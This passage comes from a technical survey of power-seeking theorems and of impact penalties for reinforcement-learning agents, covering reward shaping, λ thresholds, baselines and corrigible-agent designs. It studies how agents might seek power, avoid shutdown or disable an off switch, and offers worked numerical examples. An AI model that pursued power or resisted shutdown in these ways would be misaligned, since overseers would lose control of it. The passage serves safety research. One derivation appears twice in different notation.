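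If Sia faces a choice between two acts, with no further choices afterwards, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. If there are n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being her best one, so at least 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This is because an act beats each alternative with probability 1/2, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the others. The lower bound assumes that Sia may care about which act she performs as well as its consequences. Gallow defends this assumption by arguing that real agents can have such preferences. For example, an agent that most desires to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity. Under the same assumption, any act is uniquely best for infinitely many desires.

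A bias appears once choices come in sequence. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia is offered a different prize each day and may take it or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and her desires are random, the first has only a one in five chance of being the one she most wants, so she will probably wait. The same mechanism gives the right room a POWER of 2/3 and the shutdown state 1/2. Gallow accepts that this is a real bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and he finds two others, one towards leaving less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires.

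He denies that the tendency towards more choices amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. She gets further choices only by playing, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. In the junction example, staying alive and keeping options open coincide because the model gives the shutdown state a single option and puts all the variety in other states, but they need not coincide in other environments.

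Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his ends, but he doesn't try to get it, because the time it would take matters more to him. This point applies less to the theorems about optimal actions than to informal arguments, since an optimal policy already reflects every drawback counted in the reward. But the symmetric comparisons assume that reaching the larger set of options loses no more reward than reaching the smaller one.

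### Dreamland and the old lady

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) concentrates on the junction example. To support an argument for catastrophe, the example would have to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than a preference for keeping options open. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. He adds that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals could include benefiting humanity or saving whales.

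Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about degree. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges an earlier step, arguing that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

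In his most ingenious objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Each state might stand for some internal process, such as counting sheep. As in the n-state world above, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but once it enters Dreamland it cannot leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option in both rooms, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard its states as more or less the same, in which case the number of states was never much evidence of the agent's preferences.

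The second answer seems better, and it seriously weakens the step from "most permutations" to "most agents". A modeller decides how finely to divide the world into states, and the count changes with that decision. The theorems still hold, since they are about a given MDP, but they provide no reason to think that an agent's rewards vary as freely across the states as permutations do.

Thorstad's third objection concerns this gap. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state at most 2. Only one in eight of the ways to assign its eight values to states gives shutdown the 3. Thorstad argues that this doesn't make the agent lucky to have ended up willing to be shut down. He compares the agent's case with his own when he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to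 rearrange these four values, 18 make some crime the best option, and a longer list of crimes would raise that share. Yet his chance of becoming a murderer doesn't grow with the length of the list. He thinks an agent with some capacity to learn values, trained on imperfect but reasonably chosen data, is in a comparable position.

Turner and colleagues partly concede this in advance. They write that, without prior information, an arbitrary reward function should be expected to reward power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have some prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to specify rewards that avoid the bad incentives. The vase example gives some support to this last point, since the designer's reward was not random and the optimal policy still did harm because she had left something out. But that harm came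 from the reward's indifference to what she left out and did not depend on the count of permutations. Whether a trained agent inherits any of these incentives is a separate question about learning.

### A partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics and tries to defend the part of the idea he considers right. He replaces discounted rewards with decision trees, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices and ends with one of several outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney represents an agent's power at a given point by the set of probability distributions it can bring about from there. The agent's utilities for the outcomes are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no range of utilities ruled out. He excludes constant rewards by assumption, giving complete indifference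 probability zero because a system indifferent between all outcomes hardly counts as an agent.

If one choice makes available everything that another does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to take it. The agent's best plan may be available only through that choice, and if it isn't, the agent is indifferent between the two. If the larger set of options extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1, because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position. Tarsney thinks this covers survival, at least roughly, because a surviving agent could usually get what it would have got by being destroyed, simply by doing nothing.

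These conditions are demanding, because most real choices remove some options and add others. The permutation idea, which Tarsney also considers, applies more widely but supports weaker predictions. In his counterexample there are three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down allows a further choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. If the first two outcomes are swapped, the options from going down include the one from going up, plus another. But the third outcome has the same probability throughout, so only the agent's preference between the first two matters. An agent that prefers the first goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. With random utilities these preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make the agent more likely to go down than up.

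More generally, Tarsney shows that no measure of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the tendency yields no prediction. The tendency is more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since complete control over the outcome would include whatever any alternative offers. These results answer the complaint that nobody had stated the thesis in a general and provable form. They are a much weaker reply to the example of the old lady, because the theorems still describe agents whose goals we know nothing about. Tarsney leaves open how hard it will be to train such tendencies out of an agent before deployment.

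## How a penalty changes which policies are optimal

If the impact penalty at each step depends only on the current state and action, the penalised agent is still maximising reward in an MDP, so the results so far apply to it. The penalty only changes which policies are optimal, depending on the impact measure and the penalty strength λ.

### Three ranges of λ

In the example of the vase and the crate, suppose the designer penalizes the robot once for each change, at the move that causes it. She assigns an impact of 1 to breaking the vase and 0.2 to shifting the crate. Either change would happen on the first move, so discounting doesn't reduce the penalty. The return from the start is 0.9 − λ for the short route, 0.729 − 0.2λ for the long route and 0 for doing nothing.

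| λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | short |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.709 | 0 | short |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.629 | 0 | long |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.329 | 0 | long |
| 4 | −3.1 | −0.071 | 0 | nothing |

The two routes have equal returns when 0.9 − λ = 0.729 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 0.171/0.8, or about 0.214. The long route's return reaches zero at λ = 0.729/0.2 = 3.645. So the robot breaks the vase when λ is below 0.214, goes round it when λ is between 0.214 and 3.645, and stays where it is when λ is higher. If only breaking the vase were penalized, any penalty above 0.171 would make the robot prefer the detour, but the threshold is higher here because the detour also incurs a penalty of 0.2λ.

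Between the thresholds, the robot still sets off at once. At λ = 0.5 its best return is 0.629, so an idle step reduces that return by 0.1 × 0.629, or about 0.063.

The useful range of λ depends on γ. For these routes, the lower threshold is (γ − γ³)/0.8 and the upper one is 5γ³. At γ = 0.99 the range runs from about 0.025 to 4.85, because a patient robot loses little reward by taking the detour. At γ = 0.5 it runs only from about 0.47 to 0.625. Below a γ of about 0.45 there is no useful range, because the goal at the end of the long route is discounted so heavily that the robot either breaks the vase or stays at home, whatever λ is.

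The optimal policy also depends on how impact is measured. If the designer swapped the two impacts, giving the vase 0.2 and the crate 1, the short route would earn more reward and incur a smaller penalty, so no λ would make the robot take the detour. Errors that keep the vase's impact larger than the crate's do less harm. At λ = 1, the long route stays best for any crate impact below 0.729. There is less room for error when λ is near the lower threshold, and at λ = 0.25 the crate's impact has to be below about 0.32.

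### The penalised robot in other states

Suppose someone else has knocked over the vase before the robot starts, and the designer penalizes only new damage. The short route then incurs no penalty and returns 0.9, so the robot drives over the shards even at λ = 100. At that penalty strength, the same optimal policy would keep the robot at the start if the vase were whole.

The same holds for damage the robot has done itself. At λ = 5 it stays at the start, because shifting the crate would lower its return by 1 and reaching the goal would add only 0.729. But if someone places it one move along the long route, with the crate already out of the way, it goes on to the goal for a return of 0.81. An agent that stays put in its starting position may therefore act when it starts elsewhere.

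Without a penalty, going on from that square tied with turning back to break the vase. With the penalty, turning back returns 0.81 − 0.9λ, so any λ above zero makes the robot go on. The penalty also settles many of the ties that arise after the robot has reached the goal. Knocking over furniture used to be as good as standing still. Now it costs something, provided that the measure covers furniture, and no optimal policy does it. Even a very weak penalty has this effect, since there is no more task reward to compete with it. (If the designer charges for the broken vase on every later step instead of once, the sums change, and they depend on the baseline.)

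### Additions that change nothing

Multiplying the whole reward, including the penalty, by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, because it multiplies every return by that number and keeps their order the same. If the designer doubles only the task reward and leaves λ · I as it was, the optimal policies are the same as if she had halved λ. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only alongside the scale of the task reward and the units of impact. Lindner and colleagues note that λ in general has to convert between the units of impact and those of the task reward.

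Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious case while studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards its goal. These rewards can instead keep the agent from reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives an example in which a bicycle loses 1 on every move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, riding in a circle for ever becomes better than arriving. The slides also quote a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

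The remedy is to take back on the way out what the agent earned on the way in. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n moves from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted sum of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the additions, each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), goes to zero as n grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The additions therefore lower every policy's return from a state s by Φ(s), so V*(s) and every Q*(s, a) fall by Φ(s) and the optimal policies stay optimal. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal for the same reason.

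Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the MDP, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look best. In a particular MDP, many other changes are harmless, such as a penalty on an action that was never optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

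Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial estimates of Q* have the potential added to them. So the designer can use shaping to improve the agent's initial estimates, but not to change which policies are optimal.

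### A penalty that refunds itself

A designer could write an impact penalty of this harmless form by accident. Let d(s) be the deviation of state s from the room as the robot found it: 0 at the start, 1 with the vase broken, 0.2 with the crate shifted. She wants to charge for increases in deviation, and following the usual treatment of future quantities she discounts the later one:

charge = λ(γd(s′) − d(s))

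This is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −λd(s). When the robot breaks the vase, d goes from 0 to 1 and the charge is 0.9λ. On each later step d stays at 1, so the charge is λ(0.9 − 1), a refund of 0.1λ. The discounted refunds add up to

0.1λ × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.1λ × 9 = 0.9λ

Later increases in reward exactly cancel the initial penalty, so the optimal robot breaks the vase at any λ, even a million, although the first move looks heavily penalized when its reward is considered alone.

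The penalty cancels out only if the refunds continue forever. If the run ends after n moves and the refunds end with it, the total penalty is λγⁿd(sₙ). This is 0.81λ on the short route, which takes two moves, and 0.2 × 0.9⁴ × λ, or about 0.13λ, on the long route. The penalty then affects the choice, and the robot takes the long route once λ exceeds about 0.25. For tasks that end, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero to keep shaping from changing the optimal policy. Klassen states this condition for the undiscounted case, γ = 1.

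Leaving out γ also makes the penalty effective. With a charge of λ(d(s′) − d(s)) per step, the total over an endless run is λ times

−d(s₀) + (1 − γ)(d(s₁) + γd(s₂) + γ²d(s₃) + …)

The penalty now counts deviation on every later step, multiplied by 1 − γ in addition to the usual discounting. If the vase stays broken forever, the sum in the second bracket is 1/(1 − γ), so the total penalty is λ. For the crate, it is 0.2λ. These totals equal the one-off penalties in the example, so the same thresholds of 0.214 and 3.645 apply.

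The penalty is smaller for temporary changes. If the robot broke the vase on move 1 and mended it on move 2, it would incur a penalty of λ and then recover 0.9λ, for a net penalty of 0.1λ. If it mended the vase on move 11 instead, the net penalty would be about 0.65λ. As γ approaches 1, the net penalty for any change undone after a fixed number of moves goes to zero, leaving a penalty only for lasting changes.

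In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) built on this idea with distance-impact penalties, which add an auxiliary reward based on a measure of distance between states. They proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment, so a mess the agent makes and then clears up does not affect the total. They also extended results on reward shaping to give necessary and sufficient conditions under which a misspecified penalty leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and bounds on the error when it does not. In their gridworld tests, the penalties prevented side effects and still allowed agents to complete their tasks. A penalty on final impact suits tasks with a clear end at which someone inspects the result, but it is less suitable where harm done on the way matters in itself.

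### Plans appear in order

The example has only three plans worth considering. Turner, whose work on power-seeking is described in the previous section, analysed the case with many. Each plan has a score u, its discounted task reward from the starting state, and a total impact c, the discounted sum of its impact charges before multiplying by λ. Its return under the penalty is u − λc. Turner uses the inverse of λ, but the results are the same.

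When the penalty strength λ is very large, the optimal plan is the one with the best score among those with the least impact, which typically means doing nothing. As λ falls, other plans become optimal in turn, each with a higher score and more impact than the one before, so a plan that has been replaced never becomes optimal again. Once λ is close enough to zero, the optimal plan has the highest score of all, as it would without a penalty.

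The order follows from two inequalities. Suppose plan A is optimal at strength λ₁ and plan B at a lower strength λ₂. Then

u(A) − λ₁c(A) ≥ u(B) − λ₁c(B)

u(B) − λ₂c(B) ≥ u(A) − λ₂c(A)

Suppose plan A is optimal when the impact penalty has weight λ₁, and plan B is optimal when it has a smaller weight λ₂. Let R be a plan's score before the penalty and c its measured impact. Then R(A) − λ₁c(A) ≥ R(B) − λ₁c(B), and R(B) − λ₂c(B) ≥ R(A) − λ₂c(A). Adding these inequalities and cancelling the R terms gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(c(B) − c(A)) ≥ 0. Since λ₁ > λ₂, B has at least as much measured impact as A, so weakening the penalty never makes an optimal agent choose a plan with less measured impact.

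Turner's domination criterion gives the point at which one plan overtakes another. If B has both a higher score and more impact than A, it becomes better than A when λ falls below

(u(B) − u(A)) / (c(B) − c(A))

which is the extra score per unit of extra impact. For the two routes this is 0.171/0.8, the threshold found above.

Turner illustrates the criterion with odd jobs, where pay is the score and hours are the impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper round pays $45 for four, and tending a garden pays $15 for one. The garden job is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time. The newspaper round is better than mowing only for someone who values an hour at less than $8.33, because it pays $25 more for three more hours. Its average pay of $11.25 an hour is the wrong threshold, because it ignores the option of mowing instead. Returns diminish in this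 way along the whole sequence, with each new plan adding less score per unit of additional impact than the last.

### A buffer before catastrophe

The designer wants the sequence to reach a plan she finds acceptable well before it reaches a catastrophic one. Turner calls the sequence α-buffered if the penalty strength at which an acceptable plan is sure to be optimal is at least 1 + α times the highest strength at which a catastrophic plan could be optimal. In the robot example, if breaking the vase counts as the catastrophe, the two strengths are 3.645 and 0.214. Their ratio is about 17, so the sequence is 16-buffered.

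A designer can estimate the buffer without listing every plan. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact. Measure impact in units such that no acceptable plan has more than 1, and suppose that every catastrophe has at least 10 and that the best acceptable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst. Two bounds then follow:

- Below λ = 0.3, the best acceptable plan beats every plan that scores less than the worst acceptable one, because its penalty is smaller than its lead of 0.3.
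- Above λ = 0.1, no catastrophe can beat doing nothing, because its penalty exceeds 1 and its score does not.

Between 0.1 and 0.3, then, the optimal plan is not a catastrophe and scores at least as well as the worst acceptable plan. The ratio is 3, which makes this a 2-buffer. If the worst acceptable plan scores 0.4, the designer can do better by comparing the catastrophe with that plan instead of with doing nothing. A catastrophe gains at most 0.6 in score for at least 9 more units of impact, so it can't win until λ falls to 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The ratio rises to 4.5. (Turner calls this a 4.5-buffer, but by the definition it is a 3.5-buffer.)

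Designers often start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in fixed steps can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the robot example, a designer who lowers λ from 8 in steps of 4 sees the robot stay at home at 8 and 4, then break the vase at 0. If she knows that she has a 2-buffer, she can instead halve λ each time, and one of her values will fall within the safe range.

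A designer still needs a starting value for λ. Turner stresses that a buffer is relative and doesn't show that any particular λ is safe to start from. Turner suggests tying the starting value to a tiny known impact, such as that of making one paperclip, and weakening the penalty from there.

The most demanding assumption is the tenfold ratio. It has to hold for every catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of, and Turner accepts that the case for it will be informal. Scores must also be bounded. If a plan could score 10¹⁰⁰⁰ at an impact of 10⁵⁰, no penalty strength anyone would choose could stop it, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted the goal to have an upper limit. The theorem covers only plans from a single starting state. Once the agent is in another state, perhaps having already caused part of the impact, it faces different plans with different thresholds. The difference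 can be large, as the example of the robot at λ = 5 shows.

Even a mild penalty can reduce a trained agent's performance on its task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) compared agents at several penalty strengths in test environments where they create or remove patterns on a grid. The penalty almost always reduced task performance, and no single strength was clearly best. In one difficult task, fairly mild penalties almost completely prevented agents from finding the exit, yet their safety score did not improve. If the penalty and the safety score measured the same thing, optimal policies could not behave like this, because an optimal agent gives up task reward only in exchange for less impact. It is more likely that training failed to find a good policy.

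Inaction can also be the true optimum. *RLVP* (2026) studies training with penalties for specific bad actions that software can check, such as running a destructive command. If no attempt at the task succeeds, the penalty is often the only training signal, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. By the criterion above, every λ above zero makes a plan without impact optimal when no plan earns task reward. The paper recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising bad actions rather than lack of progress, because an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.

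### A hard limit on impact

Instead of penalising impact, a designer could limit the total and let the agent maximise the task reward within that limit. This protects against the plan with the enormous score, because the agent can't exceed the limit however large the gain. But impact within the limit doesn't lower the agent's score. With a limit of 1, the robot breaks the vase for any gain, however small, whereas a penalty makes it weigh every unit of impact against the reward.

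A limit can also select plans that a penalty never selects. Suppose a third route takes three moves and knocks over a lamp, with an impact of 0.7 and a return of 0.81 before any penalty. It beats the short route only when λ is above 0.3, but at those values the long route is better than both, so no λ makes it optimal. With a limit of 0.8, it is the best route available. Turner proves that every plan that is optimal at some λ is also optimal under some limit, and that these plans become optimal in the same order as the penalty is weakened or the limit is raised, but some plans are optimal only under a limit. So if gradually raising the limit would lead to an acceptable plan before any catastrophe, gradually weakening the penalty will not lead to a catastrophe before that plan.

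The more serious difference is that the best policy under a limit can depend on where the run began. Suppose the limit on discounted impact is 1 for a whole run. From its usual start, the robot may break the vase, which uses up the limit exactly. If it starts in the hall instead, it has to push aside a chair, with an impact of 0.2, to reach its usual starting square. Breaking the vase on its second move would then bring the total to 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is over the limit, so it has to take the long route, for a total of 0.38. The robot is on the same square with the same vase in front of it in both runs, but the right action is different, so no rule based only on the room can be best from both starting points.

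The designer can fix this by adding the impact used so far to the state. With a penalty she doesn't need to, because the amount deducted for the chair is the same whatever the robot does next.

If the limit applies only to the expected impact, the best policy may also have to be random. With a limit of 0.5 on the expected impact of the first move, the optimal policy breaks the vase with probability 3/8 and takes the long route otherwise. Its expected impact is exactly 0.5, and its expected return is about 0.793, compared with 0.729 for always taking the long route. Few designers would want a robot to decide at random whether to break the vase.

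Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, meaning the penalty per unit of impact at which the penalised problem and the problem with a limit on impact have the same solution. For the limit of 0.5, λ is 0.214, the threshold at which the two routes tie. The random policy is therefore optimal under the penalty as well, but so is either route on its own, and the penalty does not determine how the robot should mix them.

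### Low impact before the task

A designer who trusts neither a penalty weight nor a limit on impact could rank minimizing impact strictly above the task. The agent would then consider the task only when choosing among the policies with the least possible impact. This ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary compares the second letters of words only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for any number of ranked rewards, proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and used them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

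The optimal policy depends on whether low impact or the task ranks first. If low impact ranks first, the robot in the example never moves, because doing nothing has zero impact and both routes have some. If the task ranks first, the robot breaks the vase and reduces its impact only where doing so doesn't lower the reward. Ranking low impact first is therefore useful only if the measure assigns exactly zero impact to some ways of doing the task.

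A weighted sum can give the same result as a strict order if the weights are far enough apart. In the example, no plan gains more than 0.9 in task reward and the smallest impact above zero is 0.2, so any λ above 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 is certain to put low impact first, although 3.645 is already enough. If some harmless action had an impact of 0.001, the same calculation would give a threshold of 900. If impact can be arbitrarily small, no finite λ is certain to work.

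Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses such a sum to design corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent's utility has five terms, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. If the task term lies between −B and B, the weight on low impact has to be more than 2B/|c_min| times the weight on the task. For the ranking to hold, |c_min| has to be the smallest nonzero penalty an action can incur. With B = 1 and a smallest penalty of 0.01, the weight on low impact has to be more than 200 times the weight on the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy waits for the human's approval, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. The result about impact requires that an option with zero penalty exists. Where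 every useful action disturbs something, an agent with these priorities will choose the option that disturbs least, even if it achieves very little.

The extension to several rounds adds a condition that looks much harder to satisfy. Each safety margin must exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. But the margin for low impact is smaller than the weight on low impact, and B_max is more than four times that weight, because the other three safety weights are larger. As written, the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with a higher γ might accept some impact now for a later gain on a higher-ranked term. Nayebi proposes widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this would not meet the condition, because the same weights appear on both sides.

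The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state. The original measures changes in what the agent could still achieve for each auxiliary reward. Nayebi's version averages the changes in the expected auxiliary rewards themselves, based on the assistant's beliefs before and after its action. It therefore doesn't penalize a loss of future options unless the designer includes an auxiliary reward that tracks it, such as one for a working off switch. It also compares each action with an imaginary one that leaves the world exactly as it is, so in a world that changes by itself, the assistant would be penalized for changes it didn't cause.

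## The baseline from which impact is counted

In the two-route example, nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it, so it is clear what the room would have been like without the robot. Most places also change by themselves, and the designer then has to choose a baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the actual state. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write the penalised reward for a step as

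r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state and the deviation measure d gives the distance of the actual state from it. They compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the state in which the run began.
- Inaction: the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Stepwise inaction: the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its last step only.

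After ten steps, the inaction baseline is the state that ten no-ops would have produced, while the stepwise baseline is the state that would follow from the agent's first nine actions and one no-op. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise version, point out that each choice rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world already suits them. If she uses inaction, she assumes that processes under way at the start will make it suit them, and if she uses stepwise inaction, she assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

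### Interference

If the starting state is the baseline, any change in the world can increase the deviation, even the movement of a clock's hands. This gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues call such prevention interference.

In their example, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. Suppose the person would eat the dish on the third move, an eaten dish counts as a deviation of 1, and a dish beside the belt counts as 0.1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that does nothing incurs a penalty of λ(0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 8.1λ. An agent that takes the dish off the belt on its first move incurs 0.1λ × 10 = λ. So for any λ above zero, the agent does better by taking the dish away from the person than by doing nothing.

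In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. They set the task reward to zero, leaving only the impact penalty. There is an interference incentive if some policy then has a higher return from the start than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic world, neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise inaction baseline can create this incentive, because an agent that does nothing is always in the baseline state and so has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

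The same paper shows that a reward for keeping future tasks possible also fails this test if it has no baseline. Once a person has eaten a meal, no future task can involve that food, so an agent with this reward gets more of it by taking the food away before the person eats.

### Offsetting

A baseline of inaction since the start removes the agent's reason to interfere but can give it a reason to undo its own work. In another example from the 2018 paper, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off, and the designer wants it to leave the vase alone after that. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

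Suppose the belt takes three moves to carry the vase to its end, and the agent earns 1 for taking it off on the first move. If the agent then keeps the vase safe, the deviation is 1 from the third move on, because the vase is broken in the baseline and intact in the room, and the return is 1 − 8.1λ. If it puts the vase back on the second move, the vase breaks on the fifth, two moves later than in the baseline, and the return is 1 − (0.81 + 0.729)λ, or about 1 − 1.54λ. Doing nothing returns 0. So no λ above zero makes the agent keep the vase safe. For λ between 0 and about 0.65 it collects the reward and then lets the vase break, and for higher λ it never touches the vase.

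As with the robot at its goal, the reward came only once, so the agent loses none of it by offsetting.

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for one step leaves it intact, so the agent incurs no penalty for keeping it off. The definition of an interference incentive does not cover offsetting, because an agent without a task reward would have left the vase on the belt and have nothing to undo.

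### Results by baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in small grid environments. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after each move. It trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of no-ops. In the restaurant, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it removed the sushi. In the vase environment, it earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers combined each baseline with several deviation measures and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference or offsetting.

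| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interferes with two of three measures | keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction | no interference | offsets with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | no interference | keeps the vase safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, so the scores of 0 come from the penalties. A poor choice of λ doesn't explain them, because the researchers tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for every combination and kept the one with the best performance.

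In the restaurant, the exception was a measure that avoided interference under the starting-state baseline only because it gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, which is no better than no penalty. With the vase, the exceptions were some measures that penalise only irreversible changes. They avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset. The starting-state baseline's success with the vase is only weak evidence for it, because it gives the agent a reason to stop a vase from breaking whether or not anyone asked, and here that was the task.

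Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. Their agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the agents with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The agent with stepwise inaction did neither. These agents planned optimally over their nine steps, so imperfect learning of the penalised task is unlikely to explain their behaviour. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that the two groups implemented their comparisons separately and got similar results, except in one case involving an off switch.

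### One charge or many

The choice of baseline also determines how often the agent incurs a penalty for the same change. The earlier thresholds for the two routes assumed a single charge, made when the change happens. In that static room, the starting state and inaction are the same baseline, and a broken vase deviates from it on every later step. The total is

λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = λ/(1 − γ) = 10λ

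The short route then returns 0.9 − 10λ and the long route 0.729 − 2λ. The robot switches to the long route at a λ of about 0.021 instead of 0.214, and stays on its starting square above 0.3645 instead of 3.645. If a designer changes the baseline from stepwise inaction to inaction and keeps λ at 0.5, a robot that used to go round the vase will no longer leave its starting square.

Dividing λ by ten would restore the old behaviour if every change were permanent. But the robot may be able to put the crate back, which ends the penalty. If it does so on move 8, after reaching the goal, it is penalised 0.2λ on each of seven moves, for a discounted total of about 1.04λ instead of 2λ. The value of λ above which the robot stays at home rises to about 0.70, so at λ = 0.5 it goes to the goal and then puts the crate back instead of staying at home.

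Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot would leave the crate where it is. The robot has already incurred the penalty for shifting the crate, and moving it back counts as a new change because doing nothing would leave it shifted.

### Comparing futures

If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase later breaks, the simplest form of stepwise inaction never counts the breakage as the agent's impact. Right after the action, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at its last step.

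The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later step. Their results did not depend on which one, as long as the rollout was long enough to include the relevant events, but a single comparison misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare all later steps, giving the step k moves ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. These weights add up to 1. If the vase will break two moves after the agent puts it on the belt, and a broken vase counts as 1, the penalty is

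λ(1 − γ)(γ² + γ³ + …) = γ²λ

which is 0.81λ at γ = 0.9. The agent incurs it once, when it puts the vase on the belt.

Delayed effects also matter when the penalty depends on what the agent could still achieve, as in attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off for good unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step in which the agent is on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the optimal value for this reward is 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing at the first step, they put the value at γ/(1 − γ), because the best policy for the auxiliary reward then disables the switch at the second step. The difference, and so the penalty before multiplying by λ, is

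1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

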